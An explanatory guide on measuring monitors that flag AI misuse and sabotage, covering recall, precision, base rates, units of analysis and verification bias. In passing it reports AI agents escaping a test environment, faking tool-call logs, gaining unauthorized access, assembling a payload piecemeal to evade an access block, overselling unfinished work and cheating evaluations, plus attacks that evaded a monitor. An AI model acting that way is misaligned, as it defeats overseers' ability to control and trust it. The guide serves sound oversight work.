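# How to state and check error rates for monitors that detect AI misuse and sabotage

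## What monitors do and how their errors are counted

An AI monitor examines an AI model's traffic and flags cases that look harmful. Companies run two kinds. A misuse monitor looks for people using a model to do harm, such as writing malware or working towards a biological weapon. A sabotage monitor looks for AI agents acting against the interests or instructions of those they work for. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and sending messages. Some monitors are small classifiers trained only for this job, while others are general language models given a page of written instructions.

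Every monitor misses some harm and flags some harmless work. The figures for these errors are easy to misread, because one month of one monitor's results can yield 90%, 1.8% or 99.9%, all correct, depending on which count one divides by which.

### What a monitor reads and what it produces

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, lists what a monitor can use: the prompt, the agent's actions, its final output, the activations inside its neural network, and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts).

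Misuse monitors work mainly from the conversation. Classifiers on Anthropic's generally released Claude models check inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited cyber activity, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For Google's Gemini models, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, as a first step before a language model that takes more compute to run.

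A single conversation may not contain enough evidence for a monitor to detect misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a user can do harm by combining steps that are each permissible and spreading them over several sessions and accounts. Anthropic caught several attacks through compromised customer accounts only by looking across many requests over time, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is.

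A sabotage monitor usually reads the transcript of a task. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of sabotage detection, the monitor receives the user's request, the agent's messages, its tool calls (the commands it sends to other software) and their results. It is instructed to expect ordinary exploration, to judge actions and their consequences, and to finish with a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The monitor in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, gives a score between 0 and 1. METR set the threshold, the score above which a transcript counts as flagged, so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs. Other monitors return only a yes or no.

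Giving a monitor more to read can improve or worsen its performance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to the agent's reasoning raised average catch rates from 52% to 80% in METR's tests. Yet Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The designers removed the agent's prose because it might contain a persuasive excuse, and the tool results because an attacker might have planted instructions there. When they put both back, performance fell on their test of actions that overstepped the user's wishes. A detection rate therefore applies only to a monitor with a particular set of inputs, and a buyer who changes the inputs needs a new figure.

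All of this text is also only a record of what the agent did, and that record can be false. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of the agents learned to fake their tool calls, so the logged commands no longer matched the real ones. Charnock and colleagues report that this affected roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed by METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group. Even a more capable monitor reading the same logs would have had little evidence of the real commands.

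### Blocking and after-the-fact monitoring

A blocking monitor classifies an action before it takes effect. Auto mode, the Anthropic classifier that is not shown the agent's prose, replaces a person who would otherwise approve each risky command from a coding agent. If it flags a command as dangerous, the command does not run, and the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way. After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and waits for a human. A flag can therefore cause a delay as well as a refusal. The classifier that Anthropic built in August 2026 for its test environments is stricter. If a model tries to break out, the classifier blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

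After-the-fact monitoring, which developers also call offline or asynchronous monitoring, begins once the actions are over. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a process in which a monitor reviews transcripts and flags suspicious ones, and human reviewers then examine the flags and decide how to respond. Few flags reach human reviewers. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic reported that one of its monitors flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it checked. A second automated stage then discarded 95% of those flags, and researchers read on the order of 50 transcripts a week from the whole pipeline.

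Developers respond to misuse by acting against the user. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence* page describes investigators who work out what the person was doing, ban the accounts, share the findings with governments where relevant, and use them to improve classifiers. Google also disables the projects and accounts of bad actors.

The effect of an error depends on when the monitor runs. A false alarm from a blocking monitor interrupts someone's work immediately, though in auto mode it usually causes only a single retry. A false alarm from an offline monitor takes up a reviewer's time. Offline monitors are worse at preventing harm, however, because they can catch an attack too late. After an alert the next morning, someone may restore a deleted file, but they cannot take back data that an agent has already sent to a stranger. Anthropic calls asynchronous monitoring unsuitable for guarding against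 irreversible actions.

### The two-by-two table

Take an invented company whose customers run 1,000,000 agent sessions a month, of which 20 are harmful. Its monitor flags 90% of the harmful sessions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Its reviewers can read 200 alerts a month. Each session counts as one case and falls into one of four cells:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 1,000 | 1,018 |
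| Not flagged | 2 | 998,980 | 998,982 |
| Total | 20 | 999,980 | 1,000,000 |

(To be exact, 0.1% of 999,980 is 999.98 false alarms.) All the basic rates come from dividing one of these numbers by another:

| Rate | Definition | In the example | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of harmful cases that the monitor flags | 18 / 20 = 90% | Sensitivity, true positive rate |
| Miss rate | Share of harmful cases that the monitor does not flag | 2 / 20 = 10% | False negative rate |
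| False positive rate | Share of harmless cases that the monitor flags | 1,000 / 999,980 = 0.1% | |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are harmful | 18 / 1,018 = 1.8% | Positive predictive value |
| Flag rate | Share of all cases that the monitor flags | 1,018 / 1,000,000 = 0.1% | |

Readers' most common mistake is confusing the false positive rate with precision. A false positive rate of 0.1% means that the monitor flags 0.1% of harmless sessions, not that 0.1% of its alerts are false. In this example, 98.2% of the alerts are false, because harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by about 50,000 to one, and flagging even 0.1% of them produces far more false alerts than true ones. The same monitor would have higher precision if harmful sessions were more common.

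Even with a precision of 1.8%, the monitor has some value, because about one in 57 flagged sessions is harmful, compared with one in 50,000 of all sessions. However, it produces 1,018 alerts, and the reviewers can read only 200.

Real searches can be more lopsided than this. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts after three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside computers during security tests, and a fourth discovered later. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. A second stage used Claude to review those, and the search ended with the same four incidents. Precision can't be calculated exactly from these counts because an incident can span several transcripts, but the first stage produced millions of flags for a handful of real cases.

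Accuracy, the share of all cases that a monitor gets right, is useless here. It treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equal errors, and when harm is this rare, it depends almost entirely on the harmless sessions. The monitor in the example is right about 18 harmful and 998,980 harmless sessions, an accuracy of 99.9%. A monitor that never flags anything misses every harmful session but is right about all 999,980 harmless ones, which gives it a higher accuracy of 99.998%.

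A real company doesn't know how many of its sessions were harmful, whereas the invented table gives the number as 20. The company can count its flags and estimate precision by having people read a sample of them, but it can't count its misses, because nobody reads the sessions the monitor didn't flag. Developers therefore measure recall on cases they know to be harmful. According to GovAI, OpenAI and Anthropic both use synthetic attacks for this, which are transcripts built to contain the actions a misaligned agent might take. The false positive rate is easier to estimate because it almost equals the flag rate when nearly all traffic is harmless, as in the table.

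Published false positive rates and miss rates thus tend to come from different data. For auto mode, Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured a miss rate of 17% on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Because the same monitor, at the same setting, missed about three times as large a share of the first group as of the second, a single recall figure would mostly reflect the mix of cases in the test. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* avoids this problem by keeping separate false positive rates for four kinds of harmless traffic and separate miss rates for short attacks and for attacks over several turns.

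Whether 17% is good enough is a matter of judgment. Anthropic calls it a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise let the agent act without any checks, but arguably a step back for those who carefully approve every action.

### Who relies on these figures

Developers use them to decide what to release. OpenAI's leadership drew on an internal report on safeguards when it decided that the company's protections were sufficient to launch GPT-6 Astra, which had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability.

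Regulators get the figures through audits and outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues point to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must have independent evaluators test their models, and to an Illinois law, SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Legislators also ask about the figures. In a letter about the security-test incidents, the office of US Rep. Casar asked Anthropic which models, period and types of test its review of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether the three incidents it had found were the only ones. Anthropic found the fourth incident in transcripts that the earlier review had missed.

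A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers' risk reports are close to safety cases. According to METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic names the pathways by which the model could do damage, lists the factors that reduce each risk and estimates how strong each factor is. Monitoring can be one of those factors, in which case the argument depends on the monitoring's error rates. In the April 2026 update, Anthropic argued that its monitoring had enough coverage and recall to produce evidence of egregious behaviour in most of the scenarios it considered. That part of the case fails if the true recall is much lower than the tests suggest.

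A procurement specification states what a buyer requires of a product. If it includes an error rate, the vendor must meet that rate, and the buyer needs an acceptance test to check whether the product does so before accepting it. Insurers that cover losses caused by AI agents have a similar interest in error rates, especially the miss rate, because undetected attacks can lead to claims.

Suppose, then, that a vendor offers a monitor that "detects 100% of malicious activity with negligible false positives". The sentence leaves a good deal unsaid:

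- What counts as malicious, and who decided. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged on their own. That is perfect recall of a sort, but GovAI observes that it reveals little if employees notice only the obvious cases.
- What the vendor counted. A monitor that flags one action in an attack of forty has caught 100% of the attacks and 2.5% of the actions.
- How many cases the test contained, and whether both halves of the claim come from the same settings. *Parallax* (2026), a paper on a security system for AI agents, reports a false positive rate of 0%, measured on 50 legitimate actions. In its maximum-security configuration the same system blocked 18 of the 50, or 36%.
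- Whether anyone tried to get past the monitor. One of the offline monitors in the April 2026 update from Anthropic flagged 100% of a set of synthetic transcripts showing dangerous or scheming behaviour. It flagged about 0% of the attacks that used the best strategy found by a METR tester.
- Which traffic the monitor sees. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, which produced around 133 million exchanges, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. No detection rate for those classifiers covered that traffic.
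- How many alerts "negligible" comes to. In the running example 0.1% means 1,000 false alarms a month, five times what the reviewers can read.
- What happens after a flag, and how soon. GovAI asks companies to publish the share of test attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share of those that the reviewer escalates, and the time between an attack and its detection.

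## Defining a harmful event and establishing which cases are harmful

In the running example, 20 of 1,000,000 sessions are harmful. That number depends on what counts as one case and who decides whether a case was harmful. A vendor who changes either one can shift a monitor's reported error rates by a large factor without altering the monitor.

The word "harmful" needs a definition. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real transcripts, found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. Overselling means that a coding agent makes misleading statements about its work, such as declaring an unfinished task done. If severe overselling counted as harmful, a million sessions would contain 18,000 harmful ones at that rate instead of 20, and the monitor's recall on those 18,000 would be almost no evidence of how well it detects data theft.

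Definitions are easier to apply when they refer to actions rather than motives, because a reviewer can check an action against written rules but can only guess at why the agent took it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, taken to reach a goal by a shortcut. The definition covers failed attempts and doesn't require intent to deceive.

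### The unit of analysis

The unit of analysis is what counts as one case, such as an action, a session or an account. Suppose the monitor's false positive rate of 0.1% applies to each action, and a harmless session contains 100 actions. If the monitor's errors are independent, it passes all 100 actions with probability 0.999^100, or 90.5%, so it flags 9.5% of harmless sessions. The company would have about 95,000 falsely flagged sessions a month instead of 1,000. Keeping the number at 1,000 would require a per-action rate of about 0.001%. In general, if errors are independent, a monitor with a per-action false positive rate p flags a fraction 1 − (1 − p)^n of harmless sessions with n actions.

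By the same arithmetic, the 0.4% false positive rate Anthropic measured on tool calls for its auto mode would produce at least one false alarm in 33% of 100-call sessions.

But errors are rarely independent. A session on an unusual codebase may set off the same false alarm 20 times, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer sessions. In the extreme case, the monitor flags every action in one session out of a thousand and none in the others, so the session rate is 0.1%. The session rate can't exceed 10% (100 actions at 0.1% each), so the 9.5% for independent errors is close to the worst case. A buyer who has only the per-action rate can tell that the session rate is between 0.1% and 10%, but can't narrow it further.

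Recall compounds in the same way. If an attack takes ten harmful actions and the monitor catches each with probability 20%, it catches at least one with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. This calculation assumes that catches are independent, which is optimistic for recall. An agent that disguises every step in the same way will probably get the tenth past a monitor that missed the first, so session recall could be as low as 20%. Session recall also ignores timing, since a flag on the last of the ten actions counts as a catch.

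Some harm can't be seen in any single action. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that tried to get around an "Access is denied" error. One of its attempts was to assemble a payload piece by piece, so that each piece would seem innocent on its own. A labeller who judged one action at a time might well have marked every step harmless, and the test would then have recorded no misses because no case was labelled harmful.

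Recall per account depends on how the harmful sessions are distributed among accounts. Suppose one account ran 17 of the 20 harmful sessions, three others ran one each, and the monitor flags 18 of the 20. If both missed sessions came from the first account, the monitor has still flagged all four accounts, a recall of 100%. If they came from two of the other accounts, it has flagged only two of the four, a recall of 50%. False alarms also affect a larger share of accounts than of sessions. If the million sessions come from 20,000 accounts with 50 sessions each, and the false alarm rate is 0.1% per session, about 4.9% of harmless accounts will get at least one false flag each month, again assuming independence.

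Repeated cases from one source also make a test look bigger than it is. A thousand actions from ten sessions usually provide much less information than a thousand from separate sessions. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) assumes throughout that each patient contributes one sample, and tells developers with several per patient to consult FDA statisticians.

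The sensible unit is the one someone acts on: the action if the monitor blocks actions, the session if reviewers read transcripts, or the account if the company bans users. A developer can report more than one. AISI's cheating monitor labels both individual actions and whole trajectories (the full sequence of a model's reasoning and actions in a task).

### Outcomes between a flag and a pass

The two-by-two table allows a monitor only two outcomes, flagging a case or passing it. Many monitors can also refer a case to a person, warn the user, or abstain. Someone has to decide whether each of these counts as a flag or a pass, and that decision can affect the error rates more than any property of the detector.

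Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited their own system, CASCADE, one decision record at a time. CASCADE looks for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. The Model Context Protocol is a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, and so provides many places to plant such text. CASCADE can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. On 5,000 test records, with an optional language-model review switched off, it decided as follows:

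| Decision | Malicious | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 28 | 23 | 51 |
| Referred to a person | 3,269 | 155 | 3,424 |
| Allowed | 182 | 1,343 | 1,525 |
| Total | 3,479 | 1,521 | 5,000 |

If a referral counts as a flag, recall is 3,297 / 3,479, or 94.77%, and the false positive rate is 178 / 1,521, or 11.70%. If only a block counts, recall in the same run is 0.80% and the false positive rate is 1.51%. A vendor could advertise 94.77% recall and a 1.51% false positive rate. Both numbers would be correct, but they use different definitions of a flag.

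Neither pair includes the share of records that the system sent to a human, which was 68.5%. Most of those records were malicious, so the share would be lower in ordinary traffic, but CASCADE also referred 155 of the 1,521 benign records. At that rate, the invented company would get about 102,000 referrals a month from harmless sessions, and its reviewers can read 200. Switching on the language-model review turned 1,492 referrals into blocks and cut the referred share to 38.6%. If referrals count as flags, this change left recall and the false positive rate the same.

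All 23 false blocks came from a filter meant for checking outputs, which the system had run on the first 100 characters of each input. The filter reacted to words such as "password", so it blocked someone asking how to reset a forgotten password. The 1.51% is therefore the error rate of a keyword filter used in the wrong place. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could find this out only because they had recorded the reason for every decision.

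Inconclusive results cause the same problem in medicine. *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) describes a bladder cancer scan that was inconclusive for 15% of patients. The scan's precision is 99% if those patients are left out, but 58% if they are counted as positive, which is how doctors would have to treat them. Of 1,156 studies of diagnostic tests, only 35% reported inconclusive results adequately.

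The FDA suggests publishing two sets of rates, one with the unclear results counted as positive and one with them counted as negative. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) recommends a harsher method, "intention to diagnose", as the conservative choice. It counts every unclear result as a miss if the patient is ill and as a false positive if the patient is well. Under this method, CASCADE would have a recall of 0.80% and a false positive rate of 11.70%.

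That is too harsh for a referral that holds an action until a person decides. Such a referral should count as a flag. It seems about right for a warning that the user can dismiss, because the warning interrupts honest users and doesn't stop an attacker. A referral to a queue that nobody reads should count as a pass.

A monitor that crashes or times out produces no result. Shinkins and colleagues allow medical researchers to exclude test failures that are unrelated to the disease, provided that they report the number and causes. A monitor's buyer should be more reluctant to allow such exclusions, because an attacker may be able to cause a timeout with a very long transcript, and the excluded cases would then be disproportionately harmful.

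### The reference standard

The reference standard is the procedure that decides whether a test case was really harmful. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) defines it for medicine as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present, so the standard can still be wrong. For synthetic attacks, the developer knows the answer in advance, having built them. For real traffic, the standard is usually a person who applies written rules to the full transcript. The agent's own account is too unreliable to use as the standard. When AISI asked models about their cheating, their answers described it as wrong less than half the time.

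When harm is rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can greatly lower a monitor's measured recall. If labellers read all 1,000,000 sessions in the running example, recognise all 20 harmful ones, and wrongly mark one harmless session in 100,000 as harmful, they add 10 false cases to the 20 real ones. The monitor correctly flags almost none of those 10, so its measured recall falls from 90% (18 / 20) to about 60% (18 / 30).

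A test can also inherit labeling errors from the datasets it draws on. The labels in CASCADE's corpus came from its source collections and were not independently checked. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read eight randomly chosen false positives. One was an explicit request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls, which the detector had correctly flagged despite its benign label.

Two people should label each case independently, and the developer should report how often they agreed on the harmful ones. If each labeller marks 10 of 1,000 sessions as harmful but only 5 of those are the same, they agree on 99% of sessions, but each agrees with only half of the other's harmful labels. The FDA warns against relying on overall agreement for this reason, and also warns against relying on Cohen's kappa, a common statistic that corrects agreement for chance.

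Neither labeller should see the monitor's output. People search harder for evidence of disease after a positive test, as Pavlou and colleagues explain, which makes the test look more accurate. It looks more accurate still if its result is part of the standard used to diagnose the disease. A subtler form of this bias comes from rechecking only the cases where the monitor and the labels disagree, and changing the label whenever the recheck supports the monitor. The monitor's score can then only rise, because nobody rechecks the cases where both were wrong. The FDA tells developers not to calculate accuracy from a table of results revised in this way.

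### Verification bias and spectrum bias

Verification bias arises when the result of a test determines who gets checked. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed the standard correction for it. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the bias with an invented cancer screening of 500 people. The scan was abnormal for 100 people, of whom 75 had a biopsy and 50 had cancer. The other 400 had a normal scan, and only 40 of them had a biopsy, which found cancer in 5. Among those who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of the 55 cancers, a recall of 91%.

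The correction scales each group up to its full size. If 50 in every 75 people in the abnormal group have cancer, the whole group should contain about 67 cases. If 5 in every 40 people in the normal group have cancer, that group should contain 50. The scan therefore caught about 67 of the 117 cancers, or 57%.

Monitoring usually produces an extreme form of this bias, because reviewers read only flagged sessions. In the running example, they could read all 1,018 alerts and confirm 18 harmful sessions. Measured recall would be 18 / 18, or 100%, even if the monitor had missed another 200 harmful sessions. Predictive values, which include precision, remain unbiased when the test result alone decides who gets checked, according to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. That no longer holds if reviewers pick out the alerts that look most interesting.

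Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* describes a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Spectrum bias comes from the choice of cases. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein observed in 1978 that a test can look better than it is if the study includes too narrow a range of ill and healthy people. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives a hypothetical example in which researchers try a test for bacterial infection on hospital patients with clear infections and on visitors to an orthopaedic clinic. Recall is 97% and the false positive rate is 3% in this study, compared with 72% and 8% in the general population. If 10% of patients with symptoms have an infection, precision drops from 78% to 50%.

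Suppose a monitor flags 95% of obvious attacks and 45% of subtle ones. A vendor tests it on 900 obvious attacks and 100 subtle ones, and it flags 855 + 45 = 900 of them, for a recall of 90%. If half of the attacks in real use are subtle, recall will be 70%, and the company will catch 14 of its 20 harmful sessions instead of 18. The section on adaptive attackers discusses whether synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

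The records used to test CASCADE made the detector look more accurate than it was. Almost two thirds of the 5,000 records consisted of a text placed inside one of five fixed wrappers. Four of the wrappers contained suspicious phrases and appeared only around malicious texts, while the fifth was neutral and appeared only around benign ones. A rule based only on the wrapper reached 72.84% recall with no false positives. On distinct texts without wrappers, CASCADE's recall fell from 94.77% to 85.84%, and its false positive rate rose from 11.70% to 21.13%. Most of the wrapped texts were also copies of other records, so Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş count at most 1,286 independent units in the test set.

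Medical journals try to expose such problems through reporting rules like STARD, a 30-item list that Bossuyt and colleagues updated in 2015. Researchers must describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, state whether the people applying it knew the test results, and report the range of severity among the ill. They must also explain how they handled unclear and missing results, print the full cross-tabulation, and include a diagram of what happened to every participant.

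The diagram lets a reader work out how excluded transcripts can change a headline figure. Suppose a vendor builds 500 harmful transcripts, drops 30 because its labellers disagreed and 20 because the monitor timed out, and reports that the monitor flagged 405 of the remaining 450, or 90%. If the timeouts are counted as misses, recall is 405 / 470, or 86%. If the 30 disputed transcripts were also harmful and the monitor missed them all, recall is 405 / 500, or 81%.

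Compliance with STARD is patchy even in medicine. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* found that fewer than 20% of 114 radiology papers explained how they handled indeterminate results or printed the cross-tabulation. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adapts STARD for AI-based tests, with 18 new or modified items, including some on how developers handle their datasets. It covers medical tests, but a buyer of a monitor could borrow most of it.

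### OpenAI's figures for its internal coding agents

We can apply these ideas to OpenAI's March 2026 account of monitoring its own coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that the company monitored tens of millions of trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from internal attacks meant to test the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. The monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported.

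The first two figures give a rough flag rate. If one conversation is one trajectory, 1,000 alerts in 20 million trajectories would be one alert per 20,000, which a review team could easily handle. The two figures don't give precision, which would require the number of alerts that turned out to be genuine, with the staged attacks counted separately. The absence of top-level alerts is also a count of flags, and it would be the same whether no agent had schemed or the monitor had missed every agent that did.

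As GovAI's objection implies, the perfect score on employee reports leaves out any harm that employees didn't notice, so it isn't recall. The FDA calls this kind of number "positive percent agreement" when a developer compares a new test with something less than a reference standard. Suppose 100 real incidents occurred, 30 of them obvious. Employees reported 10 of the obvious ones. The monitor flagged all 30 obvious incidents and 10 of the other 70. Its agreement with the employees is 10 out of 10, but its recall is 40%.

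The figure is still useful because any employee report that the monitor had failed to flag would have been a confirmed miss, and OpenAI found none. The monitor also flagged incidents that nobody had reported. How reassuring the 100% figure is depends on the number of reports, because 300 out of 300 is stronger evidence than 3 out of 3.

OpenAI doesn't call the result recall, and it acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour in open-ended real traffic. The monitor also scored perfectly in a separate test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes. OpenAI notes that this task is in several respects easier than real use, so the score may overstate the monitor's performance there because of spectrum bias.

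### Estimating the misses in unflagged traffic

Reviewers can look for missed cases by reading a random sample of the sessions that the monitor didn't flag, but such a sample seldom contains any. The invented company's monitor has a true recall of 90%, with 2 missed sessions among 998,982 unflagged ones. If reviewers read 10,000 of the unflagged sessions, which would take them 50 months, they have about a 2% chance of finding even one miss. If they find none, the corrected recall is 100%. If they find one, it represents about 100 misses in the whole month, and the corrected recall drops to 18 / 118, or 15%.

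The same instability affects published medical results. Cronin and Vickers cite a 2004 study that reported 100% recall for a self-administered human papillomavirus test after correcting for verification bias. The study found no missed cases among the people it checked, but a single missed case would have cut recall to 70%. A random sample is still useful for setting an upper limit on the number of misses, and the section on test size explains how large the sample must be.

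Reviewers can do better by sampling more heavily from sessions that the monitor scored just below its threshold. Suppose 10,000 of the unflagged sessions fall in that band. The reviewers read 1,000 of them and another 1,000 from the remaining 988,982. To keep the estimate unbiased, they weight each harmful session they find by the inverse of its chance of selection, so one in the band counts as 10 and one from the rest counts as 989. If both misses are in the band, the chance of finding at least one is 19%, compared with 0.4% for a uniform sample of 2,000. If both misses got very low scores, the chance is about half that of the uniform sample. Sampling by score therefore makes near misses easier to find but makes it harder to find attacks with very low scores, which are arguably the most worrying.

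The corrected estimates are also noisy. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which the chance of being checked rose with the test score and only 10% of people were checked. They measured accuracy with the AUC, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The true AUC was 0.75. The corrected estimates were right on average, but 95% of them fell between 0.58 and 0.86, about as wide a range as a fully checked study of 100 people would give.

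A developer can avoid searching for real harmful sessions by planting its own in live traffic and counting how many the monitor flags. The reviewers aren't told which sessions are planted. If the monitor flags 45 of 50, its recall on the planted sessions is 90%, and the labels are certain because the developer chose them. Recall on real attacks may be different, depending on how closely the planted sessions resemble them. The developer must also remove the planted sessions before counting real incidents. Otherwise, if there were 20 real incidents, the 50 planted ones could raise the count to 70.

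Ecologists use capture-recapture to count animals they can't see all at once. They catch, mark and release some fish, then note what share of a second catch is marked. For a monitor, the first catch is the confirmed harmful sessions it flagged, and the second is those found another way, such as through customer complaints. If the monitor flagged 18 harmful sessions, 10 were found through complaints, and 9 were on both lists, the estimated total is 18 × 10 / 9 = 20, and the monitor's estimated recall is 9 / 10, or 90%.

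This works only if the two lists are independent, meaning that a customer is as likely to notice a session that the monitor missed as one that it caught. Usually the monitor and the customers both find the obvious cases, so the method underestimates the misses. In the employee example above, the monitor found 40 incidents and employees found 10, all of which the monitor had also found. The method would estimate a total of 40 × 10 / 10 = 40, but the real total was 100. If customers instead don't bother to report sessions that the monitor has already stopped, the overlap shrinks and the method overestimates the misses. A company could at least choose a second source that works differently from its monitor, and state whether it expects the estimate to be too high or too low.

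When none of these methods gives a firm number, a developer can report what it found as a minimum. AISI did this for attempted cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations. It revised its monitor several times to reduce false positives, and estimated the miss rate by testing the monitor on cheating that people had identified by hand. It presented the results as lower-bound estimates because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

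A lower bound of this kind requires removing the false alarms first. In the running example, reviewers confirmed 18 of the 1,018 alerts, so the lower bound on harmful sessions is 18. Dividing 18 by an estimated recall of 90% gives an estimate of 20 harmful sessions, whose accuracy depends on the test cases used to estimate recall.

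## Base rates and the number of false alarms a team can review

A buyer who has even a rough base rate, such as the 20 harmful sessions per million in the running example, can estimate a monitor's precision before installing it. The buyer can also start with the precision that reviewers need and calculate the highest false positive rate that would provide it. If the invented company wants half its alerts to be real, its monitor's false positive rate has to fall from 0.1% to about 0.0018%.

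### Precision from Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem is the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. Here it gives the probability that a session is harmful once the monitor has flagged it, which is the monitor's precision. Let p be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Of N sessions, pN are harmful, and the monitor flags rpN of them. The other (1 − p)N are harmless, and the monitor flags f(1 − p)N of those. Precision, v, is the number of harmful flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

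v = r p / (r p + f (1 − p))

With r = 0.9, p = 0.00002 and f = 0.001, this gives the same 1.8% as the two-by-two table.

The rule is easier to use with odds. In the example, the odds that a session is harmful are 1 to 49,999 before the monitor checks it. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, r / f, which is 900 here, so the odds after a flag are 900 to 49,999, or about 1 to 56. Ignoring the starting odds is known as the base-rate fallacy.

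A buyer can therefore learn almost nothing from the precision in a vendor's test unless the test had a realistic base rate. Suppose the vendor runs the same monitor on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless sessions. It flags 900 of the harmful sessions and one of the harmless ones, so its precision in the test is 99.9%.

Better recall would barely help the invented company's reviewers. If the monitor caught all 20 harmful sessions instead of 18, precision would rise from 1.8% to 2.0%. Halving the false positive rate instead would raise precision to 3.5%.

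### The highest tolerable false positive rate

Solving the same equation for f gives the highest false positive rate that still achieves a wanted precision v:

f = r p (1 − v) / (v (1 − p))

For 50% precision, (1 − v) / v equals 1, and f is about 0.0018%, or 18 false alarms a month alongside 18 real ones. For 90% precision, the limit is 0.0002%, or two false alarms a month. For 10% precision, the company could accept 162 false alarms a month, a rate of about 0.016%.

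An alert budget, the number of alerts that reviewers can read properly in a given period, sets a different limit. With a budget of B alerts for N sessions, the monitor's true and false alerts together must not exceed B, so

f = (B / N − r p) / (1 − p)

The invented company can read 200 alerts. Of these, 18 will be real, so at most 182 can be false alarms, which is a false positive rate of about 0.018%. Precision would be 9%.

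The two limits respond differently to the base rate. The table keeps recall at 90% and varies the number of harmful sessions per million:

| Harmful sessions per million | Precision if the false positive rate is 0.1% | Highest false positive rate for 50% precision | Highest false positive rate for 200 alerts a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.00018% | 0.0198% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 0.0018% | 0.0182% |
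| 200 | 15% | 0.018% | 0.0020% |

The limit for 50% precision rises in proportion to the base rate. The limit for the alert budget hardly changes while harm is very rare, then drops steeply as real alerts fill the queue. At 200 harmful sessions a month, 180 real alerts leave room for only 20 false ones. Above 222 harmful sessions, the real alerts alone exceed the budget, so the company needs more reviewers even if the monitor raises no false alarms. In this example, 50% precision is the stricter requirement until harmful sessions reach about 111 a month, after which the alert budget is stricter.

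Traffic also affects the tolerable false positive rate, but only because the team can review a limited number of alerts. If the company grows to 10,000,000 sessions a month with the same base rate and the same reviewers, the monitor will produce 180 real alerts, leaving the reviewers time for only 20 false ones. The tolerable false positive rate falls from 0.018% to 0.0002%.

A company that ignores how many alerts its reviewers can read misses real alerts as well as wasting time. If the reviewers pick 200 of the 1,018 alerts at random, they can expect to read three or four of the 18 real ones. The monitor still has a recall of 90%, but about four fifths of the real alerts go unread.

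### Axelsson's calculation for intrusion detection

Computer security researchers ran into this problem decades ago with intrusion detection systems, which search a network's logs for signs of a break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argued that false alarms are the limiting factor in these systems' performance, contrary to what people had thought.

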